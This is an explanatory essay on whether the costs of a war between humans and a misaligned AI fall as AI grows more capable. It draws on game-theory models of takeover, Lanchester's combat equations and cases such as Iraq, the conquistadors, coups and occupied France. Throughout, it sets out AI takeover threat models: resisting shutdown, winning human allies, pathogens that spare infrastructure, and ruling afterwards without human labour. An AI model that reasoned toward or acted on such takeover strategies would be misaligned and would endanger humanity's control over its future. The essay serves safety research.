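# Whether the destruction costs of a conflict between AI and humans fall toward zero as AI capability rises

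## What is the argument from the cost of war, and which costs does it count?

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can do most of the work humans do and pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its makers intended. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than by writing a goal into it, and more than one goal can fit the same rewards. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law-review article by a legal scholar and a philosopher, retell a case from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the AI to finish the race and rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course. The AI learned instead to circle in a lagoon, hitting balloons over and over.

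A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals conflict with what its developers, or humans in general, want. The term doesn't imply consciousness or malice. A misaligned AI with limited capabilities can be harmless, but a far more capable one might do harm, because extra resources help with almost any goal and no system can reach its goal after somebody has switched it off. This is why people fear a *takeover*, in which AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against human wishes, violently or not. A takeover would cause human *disempowerment*, the permanent loss of humans' ability to shape their collective future, whether or not the AI killed anyone.

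Some writers accept that misaligned AI is likely but still expect it to avoid war with humans. Their main reason is that war is costly, even for the winner.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and risks of AI, starts from an ordinary model of rational choice, in which a misaligned AI strong enough to have a real chance of taking over has two options. It can try to seize what everyone else owns, or it can work within a system of law, trade and compromise, get very rich, and spend its wealth on whatever it wants. For instance, an AI that wants only paperclips, the stock example in this field, could earn a wage and buy them.

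Barnett argues that even an AI that could easily take over has to weigh the benefits and costs of doing so against those of peace. The *peaceful alternative*, meaning what the AI would get by staying within law, trade and compromise, might be very good for a highly skilled worker that never sleeps. Takeover means war with everyone who objects. War is wasteful, because the resources used for fighting could have gone into something productive, and risky, because the attacker might lose. Barnett holds that both are true to some degree even against a weak opponent, so a rational AI would rather strike a deal.

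He adds some considerations about plotting and precedent. A takeover plan is dangerous before anyone carries it out, because others may discover it, and each extra ally makes discovery more likely. An AI that seized human property would also weaken the legal order that protects its own. Today's leading AI will be obsolete before long, and it might not want to live under a rule that lets the strong rob the outdated. (Barnett also doubts that one AI could outmatch all its rivals, and he argues that weak humans would leave an AI little to gain by beating them.)

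Barnett's argument holds even if an AI would win a war, as long as winning would cost the AI more than it would gain compared with staying at peace. The argument therefore depends on how large the costs are and what they consist of.

### Five kinds of cost

The *destruction cost* of a conflict is the value lost because the conflict happens. A misaligned AI may not care about much of that value. The *cost to the AI* includes only the losses that matter given the AI's own goals, including the risk of failure. There are five kinds of cost to the AI.

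The first cost is the *resources spent on fighting*. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains it with the economists' trade-off between guns and butter: a country at war spends money on weapons that it could have spent on civilian goods. For an AI, the equivalent of butter is whatever it is trying to achieve. Using computing power to plan an attack, or factory time to build drones, brings it no closer to that goal.

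Fighting also does *damage to the prize*. Human wars ruin cities, factories and crops, some of which the winner had hoped to own. An AI would probably care more about data centres, power stations and the few plants that make advanced chips. If a war for control of the world's computers destroyed half of them, the winner would gain only half as many.

Another cost of war is the *risk of defeat*. Humans who beat a misaligned AI would delete it or retrain it toward other goals, and either outcome is close to total loss by the standard of its present goals. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of losing gives up, on average, a tenth of what victory would bring, and the risk matters more if the AI is risk-averse. It also matters more if the AI is doing well in peace, because it then has more to lose.

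*Retaliation* is damage that humans do on purpose, perhaps after they have lost. Retreating armies have long burned their own crops to starve the enemy. Salib and Goldstein suggest a modern version, a "dead hand" system that would cripple the world's production of cutting-edge AI chips in an emergency. They argue that this would hurt an AI badly and humans only modestly, since most everyday computing runs on more ordinary hardware. Unlike accidental damage, retaliation can be aimed at what the AI most needs, provided that humans have the means and enough time to carry it out.

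The last kind is *trade lost afterwards*. An AI loses the future work of anyone it kills, and people it has robbed may refuse to work for it. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which never has enough chips. Even if it could repair its own servers better than any human, steering the repair robots would use chip time that it could have spent on primes. It would do better to hire people for the repairs and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can make trade worthwhile even when one side is far more skilled. The reason to trade can disappear if the AI is short of energy instead of chips, because humans use energy too. It would then save energy by doing the repairs itself and letting the humans starve.

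Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that the prospect of lost trade restrains violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But all of this evidence concerns relations between humans, and none of it covers a case where one side could do without the other's labour altogether.

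These costs can rise or fall separately. An engineered disease that killed most people but damaged no machinery would be cheap to make, would leave intact whatever the AI was fighting for, and might leave nobody able to retaliate. The AI would still lose its human workers and customers. A war over chip factories that killed few people but burned most of the factories would be far less bad for people than the disease, but could easily be worse for the AI.

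For the same reason, *harm to humans* (deaths, suffering and loss of power) must be counted separately. Goldstein lists casualties among the ordinary costs of war, and for a human government they are. For a misaligned AI, human deaths are a cost only to the extent that they deprive it of something else it values, such as useful labour, unless its goals happen to include human lives.

### What "toward zero" could mean

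The claim that the cost of war would fall toward zero as AI improves could refer to any of three measures. The first is the absolute cost, which falls if an attack uses fewer resources, destroys fewer buildings and carries less risk. The second is the cost as a share of what the AI already owns. The third is the cost as a share of what the AI could gain, which is the difference between owning everything and taking the peaceful alternative.

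The cost of war can be measured in absolute terms, as a share of the AI's wealth, or as a share of what it would gain, and an invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose an AI owns 100 units of wealth and could seize another 200 by fighting a war that would cost it 20. The war would cost 20 per cent of its wealth and 10 per cent of the gain. Years later, the AI has grown its wealth to 10,000 units through trade. A war would still cost 20 units, but that is now only 0.2 per cent of its wealth. The cost as a share of the gain could have risen or fallen, depending on what the AI could take. If humans now hold only 40 units worth taking, the share has risen to 50 per cent. If takeover instead decides who gets the *long-run resources*, meaning everything an AI could eventually use, including resources beyond Earth, the gain might be a million units, and the share would be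 0.002 per cent.

A rational AI would go by the comparison with the gain. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works this out for a very simple case. An AI earns a reward $r$ in every period. In each period there is a chance $p$ that humans switch it off for good. It can end that danger by taking over, at a one-time cost $C$ that stands for resources used up, damage and disruption. It values a reward one period away at a fraction $\gamma$ of a reward now. Takeover is then worth more than cooperation whenever $C$ is below

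$$C^* = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The first term is the value of working for ever with no risk of shutdown, starting from the next period. The second is the value of working under the threat of shutdown. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period, the first comes to $99r$ and the second to about $50r$, so the threshold is nearly 49 periods' worth of reward. This AI would accept losing that much to be free of human control. If the chance of shutdown is zero, the threshold is negative, and the AI would not go to war even if it lost nothing by fighting, because it already has everything it could win.

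The model is too simple to forecast anything. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI earns the same reward afterwards as before, which leaves out the risk of defeat, the loss of trade and the capture of new wealth. But the model does show that war becomes attractive once its costs drop below the gain, even if they never reach zero. The gain depends heavily on how safe and prosperous the AI would be in peacetime.

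### Why costly wars can still happen

Salib and Goldstein accept that a war between humans and AI would be very destructive, but conclude that under present law both sides would still choose it. They treat humans as one player and AIs as another, each with two possible moves. To "attack" is to try to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. For AIs, it includes any strategy that would keep humans from pursuing their goals. To "ignore" is to leave the other side alone and pursue one's own goals. The payoffs below are Salib and Goldstein's. The last two columns are calculated by adding the payoffs and comparing the total with the 6,000 that exists if neither side attacks.

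| What happens | AI gets | Humans get | Total left | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Only the AI attacks | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Only humans attack | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

These figures rest on four assumptions. First, a successful attacker gets to use what the loser would have used. Second, attacks consume value through weapons, collateral damage and the danger of a counterattack. Third, striking is better than waiting to be struck. Fourth, a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided assault. The exact numbers are arbitrary because the result depends only on their order.

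If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 3,000 by doing the same and 5,000 by attacking, because it captures the humans' 3,000 and loses 1,000 to the fighting. If humans attack, it gets nothing by standing still and 1,000 by fighting back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and two thirds of the world's value is destroyed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Peace would give each side three times as much as war does, but neither side can bring it about alone. High war costs make peace better for both sides, but they don't lead either side to choose it.

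Raising the cost of war does little to discourage attack. Salib and Goldstein also try a version in which a lone attacker ends up with 3,999 instead of 5,000. A one-sided attack then destroys about a third of the total value, and attacking is still each side's best move. By the same arithmetic, the attack would have to destroy more than half of the total before an attacker would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Even then, a side under attack would get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful, so a side that expected an attack would have reason to launch its own.

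Salib and Goldstein derive the payoffs from the legal status of AI. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may alter or delete it. The company will usually want to do so if the AI is misaligned, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. If the AI resists, police and governments will take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of the shutdown but shares the danger of the AI's response with everyone else. Neither side has much reason to limit the fight, since an AI that killed only one chief executive to save itself would soon face a much broader coalition.

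In Barnett's model, the AI compares war with a secure and profitable life under law. A misaligned AI today does not have that option, because it cannot own anything or enforce a contract, and good behaviour does not protect it from deletion. Barnett and his critics are closer on this point than they appear, since he also favours letting AIs hold property and sell their labour. In this model, the cost of war produces peace only if the AI also has a peaceful alternative it can count on.

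Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game to escape. Their table does not prove that humans and AIs are in one, and they acknowledge that other games might fit, including some in which each side is willing to keep the peace as long as the other does.

Their remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, to own property and to sue for harm. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But an ordinary court could enforce a small bargain, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each such bargain is worth 3 to each side, while an attack brings at most 5,000. Bargains can go on indefinitely, however, and a war of this kind happens only once, so after 1,667 bargains each side has earned more than any attack would have brought. In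 terms of the five costs, the rights work by building up a large volume of trade that war would cut off.

An AI that discounts, valuing later rewards less than earlier ones, may attack however many bargains lie ahead. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and remark that including it would generally only mean more bargains are needed. But if a player values each bargain at a fixed fraction $d$ of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than $3/(1-d)$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $d$ is above 0.9994. A less patient AI would still attack. Even for patient players, mutual attack is a stable outcome alongside peace, because attacking is still the best reply for a player who expects the other to attack. On this account, legal rights help partly by signalling which outcome humans intend.

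### Where the argument stops

The argument concerns two sides that can hurt each other. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three classes by power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, whatever goals those systems have. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. Moderate-power systems have roughly human-level abilities, give or take a wide margin. Salib and Goldstein focus on this middle class, which they expect to dominate in the short and medium term. Their practical reason for this focus is that high-power systems are "too strong to do much about".

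They acknowledge that, beyond that boundary, an arbitrarily powerful AI could attack humans "at trivial cost", with trivial risk that humans would defeat it or destroy resources in the conflict. They say the AI would need weapons that are cheap to invent and build, that devastate humans while leaving the world's resources untouched, and that act before anyone can wreck those resources out of spite. They think only an extremely powerful system could manage this. Trade might restrain even some very capable systems, because an AI that is short of chips gains more from human help as its own time becomes more valuable. An AI with no such shortage would not need to trade.

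Goldstein's work on war also distinguishes AI with human-level power from much stronger systems. He studies the human-level case using the bargaining model of war, in which the resources a war would destroy leave room for a deal that both sides prefer. He doubts that the cost of fighting will be enough to keep the peace, since each side may misjudge its chances or distrust the other's promises. He sets much stronger systems aside because "the costs of conflict decrease as disparities in power approach the limit". His example is a human stepping on an anthill, which nobody avoids for fear of what the ants might do.

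These restrictions show that the most careful versions of the argument from the cost of war do not cover the AI that pessimists fear most, but they are not evidence that the costs vanish. Goldstein supports his remark only with the example of the ants, and Salib and Goldstein are describing an extreme case. Neither work establishes how quickly the costs fall as AI capability approaches that extreme, or whether all five fall.

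Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, takes up the case that Salib and Goldstein leave out, and names Barnett among those who argue the other side. Mohseni measures the cost of conflict to the AI as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the world's resources. If humans can always do 10 units of damage, an AI that could produce 100 units would lose a tenth of its potential output, while one that could produce 10,000 would lose a thousandth. The same damage would therefore do less to deter the more capable AI. Mohseni gives reasons to expect this fraction to shrink as capability rises, but the model assumes it rather than proving it. The assumption would fail if the damage humans could do grew as fast as the AI's output. Salib and Goldstein hope for something of the kind when they urge humans to invest in defences and in ways of destroying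 what an AI would want to seize.

A stronger version of the counterclaim holds that the damage itself shrinks as the *capability gap* widens, meaning how far the AI exceeds the humans opposing it and any AI systems helping them. On this view, Barnett's two complaints about war, that it is wasteful and that it is risky, apply to a contest between fairly even sides. If the gap were wide enough, an AI might not need a war. It could persuade people, buy up what they depend on, or strike before they could respond. It would use few resources, destroy little that it valued and run almost no risk of losing, so the cost of war would no longer give it a reason to leave humans in charge.

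## Do a stronger side's losses shrink as its advantage grows?

The idea that a far more capable AI would win with few losses has a counterpart in the study of war. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down, and M. Osipov worked out similar ones in Russia. In one version, the winner's losses shrink quickly as its advantage grows. But the equations cover only the fighting, and the winner can still lose a great deal after defeating the other army, so the historical record matters at least as much as the mathematics.

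### Lanchester's equations

Suppose that side A and side B meet on open ground, where every soldier can see and shoot every enemy. Each soldier in A puts $a$ enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier in B puts $b$ out of action. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA.$$

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gets from here to the main result in two steps. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves $aA\,dA = bB\,dB$. Integrating both sides gives

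$$aA^2 - bB^2 = \text{constant}.$$

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so B must run out of soldiers first. An army's strength in this model is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is why people call the result the square law.

If both sides have equal weapons, so that $a = b$, and A fights until B has nobody left, A ends with $\sqrt{A_0^2 - B_0^2}$ soldiers, where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting numbers. An army of 2,000 that destroys an army of 1,000 ends with 1,732 soldiers, a loss of about 13 per cent. An army of 10,000 facing the same enemy loses only 50 soldiers, or 0.5 per cent. The larger army loses fewer soldiers because it kills the enemy faster, so fewer are left to shoot back at any moment.

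Lanchester thought hand-to-hand fighting worked differently, because a soldier with a sword can fight only one opponent at a time, so the extra soldiers on the larger side have to wait their turn. Under this linear law, $aA - bB$ stays constant, without the squares. The law also applies to artillery fired blindly into an area, because a larger army in that area is easier to hit. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

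Under the linear law with equal weapons, a winner that destroys 1,000 enemies loses 1,000 of its own soldiers, however large its army is. The table below shows the results under both laws for a losing army of 1,000.

| Winner's starting force | Lost under the square law | Lost under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 268 (13%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| 3,000 | 172 (6%) | 1,000 (33%) |
| 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
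| 100,000 | 5 (0.005%) | 1,000 (1%) |

As its advantage grows, the winner loses a smaller share of its army under either law. Its total losses fall only under the square law, at least when the advantage is in numbers.

Better weapons reduce the winner's losses under both laws. If each of the winner's soldiers is $k$ times as effective as an enemy soldier, the winner loses $B_0/k$ soldiers under the linear law and, once its advantage is large, roughly $B_0^2/(2kA_0)$ under the square law. Weapons ten times as good therefore cut losses to about a tenth under either law. An AI might both build more machines and make each one fight better, but only the second is sure to reduce its absolute losses.

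An AI might also start with few machines and face a great many people. MacKay argues that the square law can be misleading for a small force with much better technology, even when both sides aim their fire, because the small force easily finds targets while most of the large force can't bring its weapons to bear. Under the square law, each soldier in a force outnumbered 100 to 1 would have to be 10,000 times as effective as an enemy soldier to make the fight even. In MacKay's modified model, being well over 100 times as effective is enough to win the early part of the battle, though the small force may still lose in the end.

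The order in which forces meet can matter as much as their total strength. In another of MacKay's examples, one side has twice as many soldiers, but the other side's soldiers are three times as effective. The larger side wins if everyone fights at once. But if the smaller side can split its enemy into two halves and fight them one after the other, it wins with nearly 60 per cent of its force left. Human armed forces could be divided in a similar way in a conflict with AI, because they answer to many governments, which might not all fight at the same time, particularly after a surprise attack.

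### Do real battles follow the equations?

On land, a stronger side's losses mostly don't shrink as its advantage grows. The military historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine tests of Lanchester's equations in the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016). Most used records of Second World War fighting, including the Ardennes campaign and the tank battle of Kursk. None of the nine established the square law, and Lawrence thinks they didn't really establish the linear law either. He adds that Lanchester did not expect the equations to apply to ground combat.

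The individual studies support most of this. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) finds that neither law fits the whole campaign. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) finds that no basic version did particularly well or consistently beat the others. With the right coefficients, all of them gave about the same result.

Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, review a study of Kursk that counted only the troops who were fighting on each day. In that study, the linear law accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in losses and the square law for 29 per cent. When the researchers split the battle into phases, such as attack on prepared defences and withdrawal, every version accounted for around 80 per cent. A much simpler method, which assumed the average loss for each phase and ignored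 the size of the armies, did about as well.

Pincombe and colleagues' own analysis of Kursk is stronger evidence against the square law. They divided Soviet losses by German losses for each day. Under the square law, this ratio should have fallen on days when the Soviets had relatively more soldiers, but it rose. The best predictor of a side's losses was the size of its own force, as if each army lost a roughly fixed share of its soldiers however many enemies it faced. If that were true of war in general, a bigger advantage in numbers would not reduce the share of its soldiers that the winner lost.

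There is reason to doubt that this is a general rule. Commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting, which could link an army's size to its losses even if size did not cause the losses. Pincombe and colleagues consider this explanation and reject it as an account of the whole pattern. They also found that, for most of the Battle of Kursk, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. That weight multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers closely tracked Soviet losses. So firepower did matter at Kursk, but the number of soldiers was a poor measure of it.

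*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) finds that the square law's predictions for Kursk were worse than guessing the average, but that in one test on Iwo Jima the law did about as well as the paper's own, more elaborate model. Iwo Jima is a small island, and its defenders could not retreat, which is closer to what the equations assume. MacKay thinks poor fits are to be expected, since it is hard to collect daily statistics during a battle of constant slaughter. The battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements.

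These tests are weak evidence about very large advantages. At Kursk, the daily numbers that Pincombe and colleagues plot never differ by more than about three and a half to one. The 0.5 per cent in the worked example follows from a set of assumptions, and nobody has measured anything like it at Kursk or in the Ardennes. Evidence about greater advantages has to come from wars in which one side was far stronger.

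### Winning in Iraq and ruling it

The Gulf War of 1991 is the best modern example of a victory over a large army with few losses. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) reports that 240 of the American-led Coalition's 795,000 troops died, or fewer than one in 3,000. The Israelis' loss rate in 1967 was more than ten times as high, and the Germans' in Poland and France was more than twenty times as high. Under the square law, a Coalition twice the size of the Iraqi army but no better at fighting would have lost about 100,000 troops, counting the wounded.

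The ground fighting was similarly one-sided. In the Battle of 73 Easting, an American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. VII Corps, the force that met the heaviest resistance, destroyed as many as 2,574 tanks and troop carriers and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

Biddle rejects the usual explanations. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, so air attacks did not leave the Iraqis without weapons. Some Iraqis also fought back. By his most cautious count, their units had at least 600 tanks, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Advanced tanks aren't a full explanation either, because the US Marines, who used tanks from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

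Biddle himself attributes the Coalition's low losses to the interaction of serious Iraqi mistakes and new Coalition weapons, which let the Coalition exploit those mistakes with an efficiency normally seen only on a test range. He argues that against a more skilled enemy, the Coalition's losses would have been at least as high as forecast, even with the same weapons. Other armies had been as unskilled as Iraq's without losing so badly, because their opponents did not have these weapons.

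If he is right, a side's losses can stay high as one advantage grows, then drop sharply when it gains a second. An AI with better weapons and better judgement than its opponents might benefit in the same way. The drop would also be hard to predict. Every published forecast of Coalition casualties was too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by more than a factor of ten.

The United States fought Iraq again in 2003. It took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years trying to control the country. Brown University (2013) put the eventual cost to the United States at $2.2 trillion, including care for veterans until 2053. That is around forty times the government's first estimate of $50 to $60 billion. According to KUNC's *To Mark 10th Anniversary Of Iraq Invasion, Researchers Assess The Cost* (2013), the violence killed at least 190,000 people in ten years, including 4,488 US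 service members and 134,000 Iraqi civilians.

Nearly all of the American deaths in the Iraq War came after Baghdad fell. The military advantage that made the Iraqi army easy to beat was much less useful against roadside bombs, or for persuading Iraqis to support a new government. The United States wanted a stable, friendly country that could govern itself, and it could not get one by destroying things. An occupier's losses depend heavily on what it wants from the people who live there.

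A war can also kill far more people on one side than on the other. About 30 Iraqi civilians died for every American service member. American voters cared about both groups' deaths, though not equally, whereas a misaligned AI might not care about either for its own sake.

### When the weaker side wins

Vietnam and Iraq are famous because the stronger side did badly, so they might be unusual. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, counted all the unequal wars he could find between 1800 and 1998. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and he halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as unequal if the stronger side was still at least five times as powerful. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and it won more often over time.

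Arreguín-Toft explains this by how the two sides fight. In a direct approach, an army tries to destroy the enemy's forces or keep them from taking ground. In an indirect approach, it tries to break the enemy's will to keep fighting. The weaker side does this through guerrilla war, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, meaning attacks on civilians and other violations of the laws of war. When both sides use the same approach, the stronger side can use its full advantage and should win quickly. When the approaches differ, the war drags on, and the stronger side often gives up before it has lost militarily.

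The record fits this reasonably well. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach. The weaker side won 63 per cent of the wars in which their approaches differed, and those wars lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7.

But the explanation covers fewer of the upsets than these percentages suggest. Arreguín-Toft's figures imply that the two sides' approaches differed in only about 22 of 170 wars. The weaker side won about 14 of those and about 36 of the other 148. Differing approaches greatly improved the weaker side's chances, but most of its wins came in wars where the approaches didn't differ. Part of the reason may be that he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side.

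Arreguín-Toft was answering an older theory by Andrew Mack, who thought that resolve decides unequal wars. In Mack's view, the weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side has less at stake, so as the war drags on, the stronger side's voters or rival politicians force it to stop. Arreguín-Toft objects that great powers often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as the United States did in Vietnam, and that Mack's theory doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly. He keeps Mack's idea that delay wears down the stronger side, and adds an explanation of what causes the delay.

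By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the American side in the Vietnam War was 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam in 1965. It destroyed North Vietnamese units in almost every large battle, so North Vietnam's leaders put more of their effort into the guerrilla war in the South. The United States withdrew in 1973 without having lost on the battlefield.

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and civilians who will feed and inform them, and a ruthless enough opponent can take both away. When Russia was conquering the Caucasus in the nineteenth century, fighters in Chechnya would ambush Russian columns and disappear into the beech forest. The Russians eventually cut down most of the forest, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds. During the South African War, the British held Boer civilians in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the soldiers killed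 in combat on both sides.

Arreguín-Toft concludes that defenders lose far too much by fighting a guerrilla war if the invader shows no restraint or wants to destroy the population. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that breaking North Vietnam's will would require something close to genocide. The weaker side in these wars owed its chances partly to its enemy's restraint, which a misaligned AI might not show.

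The 30 per cent figure has other limits as a guide to AI. Arreguín-Toft's measure of power leaves out technology and skill, the advantages that decided the Gulf War. He also groups together all wars above five to one, so we can't tell from his percentages whether the weaker side's chances fall further at fifty to one. And he counts only conflicts that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. This leaves out the least destructive conquests, in which a country was so outmatched that it gave in without a fight, and so makes strength look less useful than it is.

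### Small forces that took large states

Some people who worry about AI draw on cases in which a small force captured a much larger society. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo uses such cases to argue that somewhat better technology, combined with more experience and cunning, can make up for a huge disadvantage in numbers. He considers it simplistic to assume that anyone who wants to conquer the world by force needs more power than everyone else combined.

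His earlier essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes how it was done. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. He captured the emperor by deceit, and Spain went on to take the empire. Hernán Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized major trading ports around the Indian Ocean.

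However, Cortés's 1,000 soldiers fought alongside between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors from cities that wanted to be rid of Aztec rule. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in size. Local people did most of the fighting and presumably most of the dying. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled over them too. As a result, Spain lost little in the conquest, while nearly everyone else lost a great deal.

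The usual objection to these precedents is that the Spaniards won mainly because of disease, not their military advantage. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico, smallpox struck the Aztecs shortly before the final siege.

An epidemic that kills most of a society's people and many of its leaders does more than reduce its numbers, because its chain of command may stop working. This weakens one defense of the precedent, which is that Pizarro would still have faced thousands of times his own numbers after an epidemic that killed nine people in ten. A defender can also point out that Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, but Albuquerque took ports, which is a smaller achievement than taking an empire.

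Kokotajlo said in his talk that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The cases show that the number of soldiers can be a very poor predictor of who will win. They are weak evidence that a technological lead is enough by itself, because the losers had too many other problems at the time. They are better evidence that an attacker can avoid most of its own losses by getting its victims to fight each other. An AI could try the same thing if it could win human allies.

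### Why many coups are bloodless

In a coup, a small group, usually inside the army, takes over a state without fighting a war. Coups are common. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose dataset goes back to 1950, counted seven between January 2008 and December 2010. Coups resemble what pessimists expect of AI more than conquest does, because the attackers are already inside the institutions they want to control and have strong reason to keep them working.

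De Bruin's *Will there be blood?* (2019) collected figures on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. People died in just under half of them. Earlier research had stressed that plotters gain from avoiding violence. De Bruin asked when violence happens anyway, and found that much depends on who is in power. Coups against military rulers were less violent than coups against civilian dictators.

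She gives several reasons for this. Military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed, and they are more sensitive to the damage that using force to stop it would do. They also tend to fare better after losing power than other authoritarian leaders, so they have less reason to hold on to it whatever the consequences. Coups by senior officers involved less bloodshed than those by junior officers and enlisted men.

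Many rulers set up a second armed force to guard against their own army. De Bruin found that coups against such rulers were no more violent than other coups. But according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her later book, these second forces raise the risk that a coup will escalate. Coup attempts in general are not particularly likely to lead to civil war.

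Coups suggest that a stronger side's losses depend on what the weaker side knows and expects. A ruler who sees that resistance is hopeless and expects a comfortable exile may leave quietly, but might fight to the end if defeat meant execution. Similarly, an AI with an obvious advantage could meet little resistance if humans believed, rightly or wrongly, that they would be safe afterwards. If they expected to die, even a hopeless fight would be worthwhile, and the AI would lose some of what it hoped to take.

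Most people also have little reason to resist an ordinary coup. The officials and soldiers who served the old president can usually keep serving under the new one, and many citizens' lives change little. A takeover that permanently removed humans from power would give far more people a reason to fight, if they understood what was happening.

### Can a conqueror use what it seizes?

Even if the factories survive the fighting, the winner still needs them to produce something. Many writers on international relations have argued that conquering a modern economy is no longer profitable, because a nationalist population will refuse to cooperate and the occupier will spend more on control than it gets back.

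Liberman disagrees in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He studied Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Japanese empire, the Soviet bloc and the occupation of Germany's Ruhr region by its neighbours in the 1920s. He found that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Economic development even makes this easier, because people in an advanced economy have jobs and possessions to lose and depend on supplies that an occupier can cut off. A conquered country might be worth half as much to the conqueror's economy as a willing ally of the same size, which Liberman considers a cautious estimate.

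Occupied France shows how much an invader can take. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* describes France's payments to Nazi Germany between 1940 and 1944 as among the largest international transfers on record. The paper estimates that they were equivalent to a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years. The German draft of French workers and the controls on wages and prices added to the burden.

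Liberman concludes that conquest pays, but only under certain conditions. It paid poorly when the occupier was unwilling to be harsh, when the territory was undeveloped, or when the occupier cared more about strategy than profit. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Vassals can be good for you*) called his answer firm but so heavily qualified that it was almost abstract. Liberman also compares only what an occupation brings in with what it costs, which leaves out whether the war was worth fighting and whether the occupier would have gained more by trading. Germany, for example, extracted a fortune from France but lost the war.

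Even so, Liberman's work weakens one reason to think that conquest would leave an AI worse off. In the argument from trade, people who have been robbed may refuse to work for the robber. In Liberman's cases, most of the conquered people did work. They worked at a discount and under a regime that did them great harm, but the occupier got much of what it wanted.

This also helps explain the contrast with Iraq. Germany wanted French output and was willing to use terror to get it. The United States wanted Iraqis to build a friendly democracy, and terror would have defeated that purpose. An AI that wanted electricity and computer chips from humans would be in a position more like Germany's.

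### Which features would carry over to an AI?

Better weapons and skill can keep the winner's losses in battle very low, as they did in the 1991 Gulf War. They do much less to reduce its losses from ruling the defeated side afterward, which depend more on whether the winner needs the losers' help and how far it will go to get it.

An AI that could not yet run power stations and chip factories with its own machines would need to keep skilled human workers and watch for sabotage. Judging by the historical record, this would probably take a lot of resources but be possible. An AI with enough capable robots could do without human workers. It would not have to govern a population unless it chose to, so it could avoid most of the burdens that the United States faced in Iraq. It would avoid them equally whether it left people alone or killed them.

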